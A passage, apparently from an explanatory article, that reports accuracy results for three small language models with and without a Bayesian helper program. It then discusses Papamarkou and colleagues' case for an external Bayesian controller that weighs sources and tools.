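| Gemma 2 9B | Bayesian guesses | 76 | 72 |
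| Llama 3 8B | None | 38 | 47 |
| Llama 3 8B | Bayesian guesses | 75 | 72 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37 | 34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Bayesian guesses | 68 | 36 |

The program helped the untrained Gemma and Llama, but after training, all three models did better without it. It cut Qwen's accuracy by almost half, because it could use only the model's stated ratings, which were much worse than Qwen's choices. Papamarkou and colleagues' controller would partly protect against this by learning from past outcomes how much weight to give each message, but it could not recover information that a message leaves out.

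The other reasons for a controller would still apply if language models became fully Bayesian, and Papamarkou and colleagues say explicitly that their position would stand in that case. A company may still want the lasting record of probabilities described earlier, along with costs that its managers have set and can inspect, and better reasoning within a conversation does not supply either.

Reasoning doesn't remove the problem of finding the right likelihoods either. The Bayesian Assistant updated perfectly but still did worse than the models trained to imitate it when the users were people. A controller that treated two copies of one reviewer as independent would make the same kind of error, as would a reasoning model that wrote a program with that assumption. Papamarkou and colleagues call for benchmarks in which sources share errors and tools become more or less reliable over time. Running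 a controller and a reasoning model with code on the same tasks, at the same cost, would show which is better at noticing when a second approval only repeats the first.
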